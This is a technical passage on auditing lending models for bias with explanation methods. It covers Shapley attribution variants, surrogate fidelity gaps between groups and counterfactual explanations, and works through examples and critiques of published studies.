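A small example shows how far apart the results can be. Suppose a lender's model is f = x1, where x1 is 1 for applicants with an unbroken employment record and 0 for everyone else. The protected attribute A is 1 for men and 0 for women. Half the applicants are men, and in both groups x1 equals A 90 per cent of the time. The lender approves everyone with an output of 1, which means 90 per cent of men and 10 per cent of women, although the model does not use sex. For a man with an unbroken record (x1 = A = 1), the expected outputs are:

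| What is known | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A only | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| x1 only | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Two inputs have only two orderings to average. In the interventional version, learning A never changes the expected output, so A gets 0. Learning x1 raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1 in either order, so x1 gets 0.5.

In the conditional version, learning A first raises the expected output from 0.5 to 0.9, because 90 per cent of men have an unbroken record. Learning x1 next adds 0.1. If x1 comes first, it adds 0.5 and A adds nothing. Averaging the two orders gives A an attribution of (0.4 + 0)/2 = 0.2 and x1 an attribution of (0.1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.3.

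### Whether to credit an input the model ignores

Both calculations are correct, but researchers disagree about which one measures the right thing. Kumar and colleagues report that Merrick and Taly find it paradoxical to credit an input that has no effect on the model. Removing A from the lender's system, for example, would change none of its decisions. Adler and colleagues argue instead that an input's influence includes any information about it that the other inputs contain. Their view is useful for detecting redlining, in which a lender uses location as a proxy for race. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that the two calculations give the same result only when the inputs are independent. They call the question of which method is correct "usually ill-posed" because the answer depends on which assumptions one prefers.

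Someone checking for discrimination can use the interventional version to find direct bias. An input that the model ignores always gets zero, so any other value for sex proves that the model uses it. But this version also gives sex zero in the example above, where men are nine times as likely as women to get a loan.

The conditional version reflects indirect bias, but the size of its values is hard to interpret. In the example, every man gets +0.2 for sex and every woman gets −0.2, a gap of 0.4. This is half the actual gap in approval rates because the formula splits the credit between sex and the employment record. An auditor can measure the disparity more directly by comparing approval rates. A large conditional value for sex also doesn't show whether the lender is justified in asking for an unbroken record.

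The split also depends on which inputs the analyst lists. Suppose the application form records a title, Mr or Ms, that always matches the applicant's sex. If the analyst includes it, the conditional attributions become 0.13 for sex, 0.13 for title and 0.23 for the employment record. The model and its decisions don't change, but the attribution to sex drops by a third. Kumar and colleagues prove the general result and warn that two fairness audits of the same function could therefore produce different numbers.

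As a remedy, Frye and colleagues proposed averaging only over orderings in which causes come before their effects. A person's sex may affect their employment record, but not the reverse, so sex always comes first and gets an attribution of 0.4. The gap between men and women is then 0.8, the full difference in approval rates, and adding the title no longer changes anything. Kumar and colleagues consider the method's sensitivity to the analyst's causal claims a significant limitation. In lending, those claims are often what the parties dispute.

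With d inputs, the exact conditional calculation requires 2^d distributions. Aas and colleagues, among others, have developed approximations, but these require further models of how the inputs are related, which can also be wrong. The interventional version avoids this work by combining values that may never occur together, such as an age of 20 with 25 years of credit history. The model has learned little about such cases, but its predictions for them still affect the explanation. Slack and colleagues exploited this weakness by building models that discriminated against real people but behaved differently on the artificial cases, so that the explanations looked fair.

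KernelSHAP, a common program for computing Shapley values, is defined using the conditional version, but in practice it assumes that inputs are independent and so approximates the interventional version. TreeSHAP, a faster program for models made of decision trees, follows the conditional approach but cannot assign importance to an input that the trees do not contain. If a model was trained without sex as an input, either program is unlikely to reveal that another input stands in for it.

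### The choice of background data

The background data can change an attribution as much as the choice of version. If the model is a weighted sum of independent inputs, both versions reduce to the rule that Molnar gives for linear models:

attribution = weight × (the person's value − the background average).

Suppose each $1,000 of income adds 0.01 to a bank's score. A woman who earns $48,000 applies for a loan. The average income is $55,000 among all applicants and $45,000 among women. Measured against the average for all applicants, her income has an attribution of 0.01 × (48 − 55) = −0.07. Measured against the average for women, it has an attribution of 0.01 × (48 − 45) = +0.03. Her income counts against her in the first explanation and in her favour in the second, though her score is the same.

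The first figure helps explain why she scored lower than the typical applicant, and the second why she scored higher than the typical woman. Both may be useful, but if employers have underpaid women, using only women as the background hides the effect of that underpayment. The average attribution to women's income is then zero, however large the pay gap, whereas it is −0.10 with all applicants as the background. A bank could present explanations based on the women-only background in good faith and conclude that income does not disadvantage women.

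Using a separate background for each group also distorts comparisons between groups. In *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, Popoola and Sheppard (2025) give the example of one person who earns $60,000 in a group that averages $50,000 and another who earns $62,000 in a group that averages $55,000. The two people earn $10,000 and $7,000 more than their groups' averages, so the higher earner gets less credit for income, even if the model gives income the same weight for both. If the first group's average is the background for both, the differences are $10,000 and $12,000.

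### A zero for sex or race

*Fairness Analysis with Shapley-Owen Effects* (2024) proposes judging fairness by the relative importance of sensitive inputs. For example, one could call a bank's credit decisions fair with respect to gender if gender had negligible importance in them. The idea is attractive because it gives a regulator one number to check. However, the employment-record example shows that this test fails with interventional attributions, and another example shows that conditional attributions are not always enough either.

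In *Beyond Demographic Parity*, Mougan, State and colleagues (2023) prove that a model that is a weighted sum of independent inputs satisfies demographic parity exactly when the protected attribute receives zero attribution for everyone. They then give a counterexample in which the inputs are not independent. In it, x1 is equally likely to be −2, −1, 1 or 2, and the protected attribute is the square of x1, so one group has x1 values of −1 and 1 and the other has values of −2 and 2.

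Let the model's output again be x1. The average output is zero in both groups, so knowing someone's group does not change the expected output. The protected attribute gets zero attribution in both the conditional and interventional versions. A measure that divides up the variance of the output in the same way also gives it zero. But a lender that approves everyone who scores above 1.5 would approve half of the second group and nobody in the first.

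Conditional attributions miss this disparity because they depend on averages, while approval depends on whether each person's score is above a cutoff. Real groups are unlikely to differ so neatly, but scores for people with short credit histories might well cluster around the average, leaving few above a high cutoff.

### Guessing the group from the explanation

Mougan and colleagues suggest looking at the attributions to all the other inputs. They argue that if a model treats two groups alike, nobody should be able to guess a person's group from the explanation of that person's score. They call this equal treatment and test it in four steps.

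1. Train the model on one part of the data, or take a model that already exists.
2. Compute Shapley values for a second part, leaving out any attribution to the protected attribute.
3. Train another classifier, the inspector, to predict the protected attribute from these Shapley values.
4. Measure the inspector's success on a third part.

The inspector's success is measured by the AUC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen member of one group than to a randomly chosen member of the other. Under equal treatment the AUC is 0.5, the same as for guessing. If it is clearly higher, the analyst can examine the inspector to find out which attributions revealed the group. Although the test requires data on each person's group, it can be run without knowing who repaid, an advantage that Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature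 Attributions Distributions*, stresses for models already in use.

Equal treatment in this sense guarantees demographic parity. A person's score is the sum of the attributions plus a constant, so if the attributions are unrelated to group, the score must be too. The reverse does not hold, because differences between attributions can cancel. In one of the paper's examples, the model is f = x1 + x2. For women, x1 averages 2 and x2 averages −2, and for men the averages are reversed. The totals have the same distribution in both groups, so any threshold gives equal approval rates. The attributions still have different distributions in the two groups, even though the paper centres each group's attributions on that group's own average. The difference is far greater with the interventional version and a single background for everyone. The first input then lowers the score of every man and raises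 that of nearly every woman, so an inspector could use the attributions to tell men and women apart almost perfectly.

Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes such cases as biases that cancel out, but goes too far in claiming that an inspector that beats chance "proves that the model is treating groups differently". The model in the example applies the same formula, x1 + x2, to everyone, and the explanations differ because the inputs do. With a weighted sum, an inspector can beat chance whenever the model gives weight to an input that is distributed differently in the two groups. If women applicants earn less than men on average, a bank that uses income will fail the test even if it applies the same rule to everyone.

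The test is more useful for finding inputs worth debating. It improves on simply checking which inputs differ between groups, because inputs the model ignores do not affect its result. A bank could collect postcodes that are strongly correlated with race and pass the test if its model gives them no weight. If the bank fails, someone still has to decide whether income, or whatever other input revealed the group, is a legitimate basis for lending.

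### Race and loan size in New York mortgages

US lenders must report their mortgage applications under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, and the public records include the applicant's race. Agarwal, Muckley and Neelakantan (2023), in *Countering racial discrimination in algorithmic lending*, used 157,269 applications from New York in 2017 to predict which ones a lender would decline after the application had met a government-backed guarantor's standards. They gave their models race and six other inputs: gender, income, and the amount, purpose, type and lien status of the loan. For each input, they added up its Shapley values across all applicants, then expressed the size of that sum as a share of the total for all inputs.

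Race accounted for about 33 per cent in a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability, and 4 per cent in a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Because the forest also predicted at least as well, it was called the ethically preferable model.

A second analysis of the same applications casts doubt on that conclusion. Giudici and Neelakantan, in *Shapley values and fairness*, divided them at the median loan amount and trained new models on each half. They obtained these shares for race:

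| | All loans | Smaller loans | Larger loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 34% | 13% | 43% |
| Random forest | 3% | 1% | 91% |

The paper describes the forest's result as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship present within groups disappears in the combined data. On this reading, a lender that checked only the overall figure would have cleared a model that relied heavily on race for large loans.

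Overall figures can hide a penalty of this kind. Shapley values divide the effect of a combination of inputs among those inputs. If a model marks down only Black applicants who request large loans, part of the penalty is attributed to race and part to loan amount. Kumar and colleagues work out an extreme case in which the output is the product of independent inputs that each average zero. Every input then gets the same credit, whatever its value.

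However, the mortgage figures do not establish that this happened. The 91 per cent comes from a separate forest trained only on larger loans, while race's 3 per cent share comes from the original forest. To find out whether the original forest relied on race for large loans, the researchers would have had to explain its predictions for those loans. They also compare how the inputs rank for smaller and larger loans and find no significant correlation. With only six inputs, the test could hardly have found one, and the lack of a significant correlation does not show that the rankings differ.

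A more basic problem is that Shapley values can cancel out when they are added up with their signs. Suppose a model is a weighted sum in which being Black adds w to the predicted risk of refusal, and 8 per cent of applicants are Black, as in these data. With all applicants as the background, each Black applicant gets +0.92w for race and each white applicant gets −0.08w. The average is 0.08 × 0.92w − 0.92 × 0.08w, which is zero however large w is. In a logistic regression that predicts probabilities, the values do not cancel exactly, but the remainder is a poor guide to how much the model relies on race.

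The published results suggest that cancellation between positive and negative Shapley values matters. When Agarwal and colleagues changed how they balanced declined and approved loans in their sample, the weight on race in the logistic regression rose from 0.36 to 0.45, but its share of the Shapley totals fell from 33 to 17 per cent. Adding up absolute values would have avoided the cancellation. Their comparison of the two models may still hold, because a second measure, based on differences between applicants' predictions, also gave race a larger share in the regression (8 per cent) than in the forest (2 per cent).

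The data have weaknesses too. The researchers took their "declined" loans from a category described as "approved but not accepted". That phrase would ordinarily cover applicants who turned down a lender's offer, so the models may have been partly predicting which applicants would do so. *Counterfactual Fairness in Mortgage Lending via Matching and Randomization* (2021) notes that public mortgage records also lack credit scores. If credit scores are correlated with race, a model without them may use race as a substitute, just as Isley and colleagues suggested a hiring model might use gender. A large attribution to race would then accurately describe the researchers' model, but it would not show that lenders had used race in the same way.

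Atif and Giudici (2026), in *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness*, used 446,902 New York applications from the same year, of which lenders had declined about 18 per cent. They left race out of the inputs, so an interventional attribution to it would have been zero by definition, and used it only to compare the models' errors between racial groups. They trained a logistic regression, a random forest, a gradient-boosted model (which adds up many small trees) and a neural network. To test for a disparity, they shuffled the race labels 2,000 times. The shuffled labels almost never produced a difference in errors as large as the real one (p = 0.0005 for all four models).

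Unequal errors alone are not evidence that a model has used a proxy, since one group's outcomes may be harder to predict from the available inputs. To look for the source of the disparity, Atif and Giudici removed one input at a time and retrained. Removing the purpose of the loan raised their fairness score most, from 0.67 to 0.75 for the random forest, but the disparity remained statistically significant. Even this improvement is doubtful, because in their own simulation the score also rose when they deliberately made predictions for a small minority less reliable. Removing loan purpose also raised the statistic behind their significance test, which corrects for unequal group sizes, from 19 to 41, suggesting a larger disparity.

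### Equal outcomes and different reasons

A model that approves men and women at the same rate might still approve men for their incomes and women for their long employment. Two groups of researchers have looked for such differences, but they measure different things.

Zhao, Wang and Derr (2023), in *Fairness and Explainability*, measure whether explanations are equally good for each group. They compare the quality of explanations rather than their content, because explanations naturally vary and deciding which differences amount to bias takes expert knowledge. They score an explanation by hiding the input it ranks as most important and checking whether the model's prediction gets worse. If hiding it makes no difference, the explanation has picked the wrong input. Among the highest-scoring explanations, they then compare how often each group appears and each group's average score.

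They tested this on German credit records, criminal recidivism records and two sets of school results. They also designed a training method that pushes the network's internal representations of the two groups closer together, both with and without the most important input. On the German data, an ordinary neural network had a gap of 39.8 percentage points between the groups' rates of favourable predictions. Two existing fairness methods reduced the gap to 24.6 and 20.5 points, and the new method reduced it to 7.2.

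The gap in how often each group had high-quality explanations grew instead, from 4.5 points for the ordinary network to 16.1 and 7.2 for the existing methods and 10.0 for the new one. So making outcomes more equal does not necessarily make explanations equally good. But the results varied a lot between runs, and the two existing methods used a simpler type of model than the network, which may explain some of the difference. On the recidivism data, the new method reduced this gap from 4.5 to 2.0 points. These figures don't show whether the model relied on the same inputs for each group, since two explanations can be equally accurate and cite different inputs.

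Popoola and Sheppard do compare the reasons. For each person in the data, they find someone in the other group who has the same recorded outcome and the most similar finances. They explain both predictions with integrated gradients, an attribution method that adds up the model's sensitivity to each input along a straight line from a reference case to the person. Both explanations use the same reference case. They scale each list of attributions to length 1, which gives g for the first person and g′ for the second, and compute

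score = ½ × ‖g − g′‖.

A score of 0 means the inputs have the same relative influence on both predictions, and a score of 1 means every influence is reversed. Pairs with the same prediction but clearly different attributions count as hidden bias.

The researchers compared an ordinary neural network, five methods for making outcomes fairer, and a network that they trained to keep this score low. They used artificial data, German credit records, US census data on income, and 2024 mortgage records. These are the average scores, with the percentage of people in the hidden-bias category in brackets:

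| | Ordinary network | Five fairness methods | Trained for similar reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 0.56 (68%) | 0.54–0.56 (68–92%) | 0.21 (17%) |
| Census income | 0.48 (68%) | 0.48–0.60 (67–93%) | 0.08 (1%) |
| Mortgages | 0.36 (51%) | 0.36–0.40 (50–53%) | 0.16 (1%) |
| Artificial data | 0.29 (39%) | 0.29–0.62 (39–99%) | 0.28 (30%) |

Popoola and Sheppard conclude that a model's fair outcomes can hide unequal reasoning, and that this amounts to prohibited disparate treatment under US lending law. The German figures support this only weakly, because the outcomes there were not fair. With the three methods that put about 90 per cent of people in the hidden-bias category, error rates for men and women still differed by 18 to 34 percentage points, compared with 21 for the ordinary network.

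The mortgage models come closer to supporting the argument. The ordinary network had an error gap of less than one point, yet the measure still flagged hidden bias for half the applicants. But the network's AUC was 0.998, whereas the best model that Atif and Giudici trained on New York mortgages reached 0.74. An AUC so close to perfect suggests that one of the inputs may have revealed the lender's decision.

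It is also uncertain how much of the score reflects race or sex. The matched people also differ in their finances, so Popoola and Sheppard acknowledge that their attributions will differ somewhat even if a model treats everyone identically. They expect close matching to keep this difference small, but the scaling can magnify it. Suppose a model adds 0.01 for each $1,000 of income, for men and women alike. A man earns $1,000 more than the reference case and a woman $1,000 less. They have the same debts, for which the model subtracts 0.01 each. His attributions are +0.01 for income and −0.01 for debts, and hers are −0.01 and −0.01. Their score is 0.71, higher than any average in the table, although the model applied the same formula to both.

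The study does not compare men with similar men, or women with similar women. Such a comparison would show how large the score is when group plays no part. The artificial data give some idea of that size. In those data, the correct decisions depended only on financial inputs unrelated to group, and the ordinary network learned those decisions almost perfectly, yet 39 per cent of people still fell into the hidden-bias category.

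Training a network to give similar reasons may make its predictions less useful in a way that the headline figures don't show. In one experiment on the German data, the researchers added only the penalty for dissimilar reasons, with no requirement about outcomes. The share of people in the hidden-bias category fell from 70 to 21 per cent, and the gap in error rates fell to zero. They took this as a sign that consistent reasoning leads naturally to fair outcomes. The network's F1 score, which combines the share of approved people who were good risks with the share of good risks it approved, was 0.8235. About 70 per cent of the people in these records are good risks, so a bank that approved every applicant would also have an F1 score of 0.8235 and an error gap of zero.

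## Simplified copies of a model and whom they describe badly

Rudin objected to surrogates, the readable copies of complex models, because they must sometimes be wrong and nobody knows when. If a copy's errors mainly involve one group, it can also misrepresent how the model treats that group.

### Copying the whole model

To make a global surrogate of the bank's loan model, an analyst runs the model on a set of past applications and records each decision. She ignores the repayment records, because the surrogate has to predict the model's decisions, right or wrong. A tree-fitting program then finds the question that best separates the approvals from the refusals, such as whether debts exceed 40 per cent of income. It splits each resulting group with a further question, and stops while the tree is still short enough to read. Finally, the analyst measures the tree's fidelity, which is the share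 of held-back applications on which the tree and the model give the same answer.

A tree with three levels of questions has at most eight endpoints, so it has to lump together people whom the model distinguishes. Like most learning algorithms, the program minimises average error, so the tree can describe a small group badly and still have high fidelity.

### Copying the model around one applicant

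LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) proposed in *Why Should I Trust You?*, copies the model only in the neighbourhood of a single case. For an applicant whom the bank has refused, it works like this:

1. Generate several thousand variations of her application by randomly changing inputs such as income and debts.
2. Run the model on each variation and record the score.
3. Give each variation a weight that shrinks with its distance from her real application.
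4. Fit a weighted sum of a few inputs to the scores, so that errors on nearby variations count most.

The coefficients of this sum are the explanation. In symbols, LIME chooses the surrogate g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z))².

Here f is the model, x the applicant and z a variation. Ω penalises complexity, in practice by limiting g to a set number of inputs. The weight is πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is distance. A variation at distance σ has a weight of 0.37, and one at twice that distance has a weight of 0.02. The analyst or the software has to choose σ, which sets the size of the neighbourhood.

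LIME can expose biased data. Ribeiro and his co-authors used it to explain a classifier that distinguished online posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94 per cent accuracy. Its explanation for one post listed the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class.

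The inventors also warned that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the case, no faithful line may exist. They suggested measuring the surrogate's fit on the variations and reporting it to the user. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) points out that a good average fit can hide an error at the applicant's own application, because most variations may lie some way from it, where the surrogate fits better. It recommends keeping the average but also checking the surrogate's output for the applicant herself.

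### How a 20-point gap can disappear

Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans, 800 from a majority group and 200 from a minority. The model approves 60 per cent of the majority and 40 per cent of the minority. An analyst fits a decision tree that agrees with the model on 95 per cent of applicants. Of the 50 applicants on whom they disagree, 40 are minority applicants whom the model refuses and the tree approves. The other ten are majority applicants, five approved only by the model and five only by the tree.

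| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 800 | 200 |
| Model approves | 480 (60%) | 80 (40%) |
| Model refuses, tree approves | 5 | 40 |
| Model approves, tree refuses | 5 | 0 |
| Tree approves | 480 (60%) | 120 (60%) |
| Fidelity | 98.75% | 80% |

Someone who checked the tree instead of the model would find demographic parity, even though the model's approval rates differ by 20 percentage points between groups. This can happen by accident, but a bank that wanted to hide the gap could also search for such a tree.

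Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, prove the general relation:

surrogate's gap = model's gap + (average error for the minority − average error for the majority).

The gap is the minority's approval rate minus the majority's, and the error is the surrogate's output minus the model's. In the example, −0.20 + (0.20 − 0) = 0.

The errors in this formula are signed, so they can cancel. If the tree had wrongly approved 20 minority applicants and wrongly refused 20 others, its fidelity for the minority would still be 80 per cent, but it would show the full 20-point gap. The gap can also be wrong when fidelity is equal. A tree that wrongly approves 5 per cent of the minority and wrongly refuses 5 per cent of the majority has 95 per cent fidelity for both groups, yet it shows a gap of 10 points instead of 20. An auditor therefore needs both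 the share of disagreements in each group, to judge how far individuals can rely on their explanations, and the average signed error in each group, to judge whether the comparison between groups is right.

### Fidelity in four datasets

Balagopalan and her colleagues measured fidelity gaps on four datasets. Their models predicted whether people in US census data earned more than $50,000, whether law students would pass the bar exam, whether intensive-care patients would die, and whether defendants in ProPublica's data would reoffend. The researchers compared men with women in the census and hospital data, five racial groups of students, and two racial groups of defendants. For each task, they trained a logistic regression and a neural network without the protected attribute, then explained both with LIME, Shapley values, a shallow decision tree, and a generalised additive model, which fits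 a separate curve for each input and adds the results.

These are the average differences between groups in how often the surrogate's decision matched the model's, in percentage points:

| | LIME, logistic regression | LIME, neural network | Tree, logistic regression | Tree, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 2.4 | 20.6 | 4.5 | 3.4 |
| Bar exam | 1.5 | 12.2 | 2.8 | 7.4 |
| Intensive care | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
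| Reoffending | 0.3 | 2.4 | 0.1 | 2.3 |

The paper's summary reports gaps of up to 7 per cent between groups, and fidelity up to 21 per cent below average for disadvantaged groups. The 21 per cent figure comes from the bar-exam network, where LIME's fidelity for the worst-described racial group was 21.4 points below average. The 7 per cent figure is well below the largest gap in the table. It seems to refer to the AUC, which here measures how well the surrogate ranks people whom the model accepts above those it rejects. LIME's largest AUC gap was 6.6 points.

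Despite the 20.6-point gap, LIME's average error in the score differed between men and women by only 0.8 points. By the formula above, a comparison of the two sexes' average scores using LIME would have been nearly right, but LIME's explanations of individual decisions would have been misleading much more often for one sex than the other.

Fidelity was lowest for the largest group in seven of the 16 combinations of data, model and global surrogate, so the smaller group did not always get the worse description. People usually want short explanations, but LIME's gaps in fidelity between groups tended to grow when the researchers restricted it to fewer inputs.

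To estimate the effect on decisions, the team simulated an admissions officer who sees a prediction about the bar exam and an explanation of it. They assumed that when the prediction was correct, the officer decided correctly 93 per cent of the time with a good explanation and 90 per cent with a poor one. When it was wrong, they assumed 65 and 68 per cent, because they expected a poor explanation to make people trust a bad prediction less. The figures for good explanations came from an experiment on beer reviews, and the other two were reasonable guesses. The team kept average fidelity at 85 per cent, varied the gap between the sexes from 0 to 15 points, and found that larger gaps made decisions less accurate for the sex that the simplified copy described less well. They estimated that this would lead to more than 200 wrong decisions a year among 60,000 applicants.

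That is about one applicant in 300. The direction of the effect depends on the assumptions. In this simulation, poor explanations do harm when the model is right and help when it is wrong. If the model were right less than about 52 per cent of the time, the group with worse explanations would get better decisions. The researchers say the result needs testing on real people.

### A second definition of fidelity

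A surrogate can reproduce a model's decision and still misidentify the inputs behind it. In *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) tested for this by adding a little random noise to every input except the five that an explanation ranked highest, then measuring how far the model's prediction moved. A large movement means the explanation has left out something important. For logistic regressions, they also checked whether the top five inputs were the ones with the largest weights in the model.

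Researchers applied six methods to German credit records, school results and COMPAS data. They compared the explanations' fidelity, how much they changed after small changes to a person's inputs, how much they varied between runs of the program, and how many inputs they used. Of 162 comparisons between groups, 18.5 per cent showed a statistically significant difference, where chance alone would produce about 5 per cent. In the noise test, 11 of 36 comparisons showed a difference, and seven of those involved neural networks.

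LIME did fairly well in Dai's study, with a significant difference in only one of its nine fidelity comparisons. Shapley values did worst, with significant differences in four of nine. Balagopalan and colleagues had instead found no gap for Shapley values when the explanation used every input. Both results can be true because Shapley values add up to the model's output by construction, so the full set always reproduces the decision, but the five largest may still omit something that matters, and do so more often for one group. A bank could therefore make the same method look good or bad by choosing how to define fidelity. The tests in Dai's study could also easily have missed moderate gaps, since each compared only five random splits of the data.

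### What in the data widens the gap

Popoola and Sheppard attribute poor explanations for minorities partly to sparse data. Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024) tested this and three other possible causes in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*. They simulated a population of 20,000 with an advantaged and a disadvantaged group, and changed one property of the training data at a time. They then trained a logistic regression and a neural network and measured LIME's fidelity for each group. The table gives the gap in fidelity between the groups, in percentage points, before and after each change. The models in the first three rows did not use group membership as an input.

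| Change to the training data | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Disadvantaged group falls from 50% to 5% of the data | 0.21 → 0.23 | 0.19 → 0.19 |
| Data cover 20% instead of 100% of that group's range on one input | 0.08 → 0.05 | 0.18 → 0.84 |
| Relation between input and outcome differs strongly, not moderately, between groups | 0.09 → 0.04 | 3.70 → 27.63 |
| Effect of an omitted input on the outcome rises from 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.27 → 1.55 |

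A group's small share of the data did not widen the gap by itself. With 20,000 people, even 5 per cent of the training data is several hundred cases, and these came from the group's full range. The gap widened when part of that range was missing, when the models lacked an important input, and most of all when the same input affected the two groups' scores differently. In the strongest version of this last test, each extra unit of the input added 0.5 to the advantaged group's underlying score and subtracted 1.5 from the other group's.

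A neural network can learn both patterns even without the group as an input. In this simulation, the input took such different values in the two groups that the network could usually infer the group from it. LIME then fitted a straight line to a bend in the model, which probably reduced its fidelity. Popoola and Sheppard similarly argue that linear surrogates do worse for minorities whose cases lie near a complicated boundary.

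The logistic regression had almost no fidelity gap because it could not learn the second pattern. Its predictions became less accurate for the disadvantaged group as the two patterns diverged, but LIME's explanations still matched those predictions. A small fidelity gap is therefore a poor reason to choose the simpler model if it predicts poorly for one group.

Leaving out the protected attribute, the usual legal precaution, can make explanations either more equal or less equal. When part of the range was missing, removing the group from the network's inputs reduced the gap from 4.5 points to 0.8. When the relation differed between groups, removing it increased the gap from 5.9 points to 27.6.

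The researchers repeated the tests on the census income data, where they called men the disadvantaged group because the models predicted men's incomes less accurately. Leaving out sex reduced the network's fidelity gap from 7.8 to 6.7 points, and leaving out nationality reduced it from 8.3 to 7.0, whereas the corresponding omissions had widened the gap in the simulations. The researchers nevertheless describe their findings on differing relations and omitted inputs as consistent with the simulation. The results may differ because real data combine several of these causes at once, or because nationality matters little to income. The simulation shows that each cause can produce a gap in LIME's fidelity, but a bank cannot use it to identify which cause is producing a gap in its own records.

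### Tests on language and house prices

More recent work mostly supports the finding that explanations can differ in quality between groups, though it often measures something other than how well a surrogate agrees with its model. In *Gender Bias in Explainability*, Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) applied six explanation methods, including LIME, to five language models that classify text. Some of their test sentences came in pairs that differed only in gendered words, such as "she" and "he". Across 5,040 combinations of data, model, method, measure and random seed, 72.4 per cent showed a significant difference between male and female texts. The difference was of considerable size in 54.8 per cent of all combinations and in 57 per cent of those using LIME.

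The team then trained two models from scratch only on the paired sentences, which were perfectly balanced by gender. More than 80 per cent of these runs still had a significant difference, and the researchers concluded that the explanation methods themselves contribute to it.

That conclusion goes slightly beyond the evidence. The task in the balanced data was to identify gender, and a model can do this by looking for "she" and "her" and answering "male" whenever it finds neither. Such a model would treat the two halves of a balanced dataset differently, so accurate explanations of it would also differ between them. This may have happened in the study, since for a given model the different methods tended to favour the same gender on measures of faithfulness. The disparities were also less frequent in a task using COMPAS records converted to text, where gender matters less.

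A surrogate's fidelity can also vary with income. In *Faithful to What?* (2025), a linear surrogate imitated a neural network that predicted California house prices. Its fidelity score was about 0.65 both on ordinary test data and in the high-income tail, but 0.289 in the low-income tail, where the network's behaviour was highly non-linear. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) found a related mechanism in language models' prose explanations. Certain input values triggered factual errors regardless of a person's group, and the explanations were less faithful for groups in which those values were more common.

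### Attempts at repair

The most direct remedy is to fit the surrogate again, giving more weight to its mistakes. Balagopalan and colleagues did this for LIME using Just Train Twice, which fits one line, then fits a second with extra weight on the variations where the first disagreed with the model. This narrowed the gaps for the neural networks in three of the four datasets but had no effect on the reoffending data, and gaps of one or two points remained. For trees, the researchers repeated cases from smaller groups until all groups were the same size. That did not reliably help, and it made the gap considerably larger for the logistic regression on intensive-care data. This result is less surprising given the later simulation, in which a group's share of the data had little effect.

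In 2021, Dai and colleagues proposed adding a penalty to LIME's objective so that the surrogate keeps the model's fairness properties. Mhasawade and colleagues point out that Dai's group said little about how this would improve fidelity. The penalty may not improve it. In the example of the 1,000 applicants, a tree could restore the 20-point gap by refusing 40 of the minority applicants whom the model approves. The tree's approval rates would then match the model's, but its fidelity for the minority would fall from 80 to 60 per cent.

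Changing the model narrows the fidelity gaps more, but large gaps in AUC can remain. When Balagopalan's team retrained the bar-exam network to bring it closer to demographic parity, the tree's fidelity gap fell from 7.4 points to 0.8. But the network came close to parity by predicting that more than 99 per cent of students would pass, which a tree can easily copy, and the gap in AUC was still 7 points. In the intensive-care data, the researchers kept only ten inputs that carried almost no information about sex. The gaps in agreement fell to between 0 and 0.6 points, though for trees the gap in AUC remained as high as 6.6.

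*Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) also changes the model, training a language model to suppress demographic information and to give explanations that match the reasons people had marked in the text. Its explanations agreed better with people than those of two standard models and differed less between groups. Some improvement was to be expected, because the training rewarded that kind of agreement. An explanation can also match human reasons closely without accurately describing how the model works.

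Whatever repair a bank tries, it can at least publish its surrogate's fidelity for each group, as Balagopalan and colleagues recommend. For the tree in the example, this would be 99 per cent for the majority and 80 per cent for the minority. Even the lower figure would overstate the tree's fidelity for refused minority applicants, who are the most likely to want an explanation. The model refuses 120 of them, and the tree classifies 40 of those 120 as approved.

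## Advice on reversing a refusal, and lenders' stated reasons

A refused applicant may care less about how the bank's model works than about how to get the loan. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have to change for her to get it. The program that finds this explanation runs the bank's own model, so it avoids the errors of a surrogate model. US lenders must also give refused applicants the main reasons for the refusal. Both the counterfactual explanation and the lender's stated reasons can be true and still leave out a bias.

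### Finding the smallest change

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed the method in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). Their program minimises the sum introduced with the loan example,

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

by adjusting the inputs in small steps. If the resulting score is still too far from the target y′, the program raises λ, so that missing the target costs more, and searches again.

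The distance d determines which change counts as smallest. Dollars of debt and years of credit history have no common unit, so Wachter and her co-authors divided each change by how much that input typically varies between people and added the results.

The applicant who scored 0.46 needs another 0.04. Suppose each $1,000 of debt lowers her score by 0.008, each $1,000 of income raises it by 0.005, and the typical variation is $5,000 for debts and $6,000 for income. Repaying $5,000 would be enough and has a distance of 1. Earning $8,000 more would also be enough but has a distance of 1.33, so the program suggests repaying the $5,000. If the analyst instead uses straight-line distance (the square root of the summed squares), the smallest change is to repay $3,200 and earn $2,880 more, which has a distance of 0.8. Both answers are correct because each is the smallest change under the distance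 measure used.

To turn such an answer into advice, the analyst has to add limits, because an applicant cannot get younger or take out 0.7 of a loan. Fang, Chen and Ansell (2026), in *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions*, sort inputs into those that can take any realistic value, those that change in whole steps, and those that must stay fixed. They also assign each input a measure of the effort needed to change it, which the lender can estimate or the applicant can set to suit her circumstances. Following the advice still does not guarantee approval, because the lender may have changed its model or policy by the time she applies again.

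### Changes the program may not suggest

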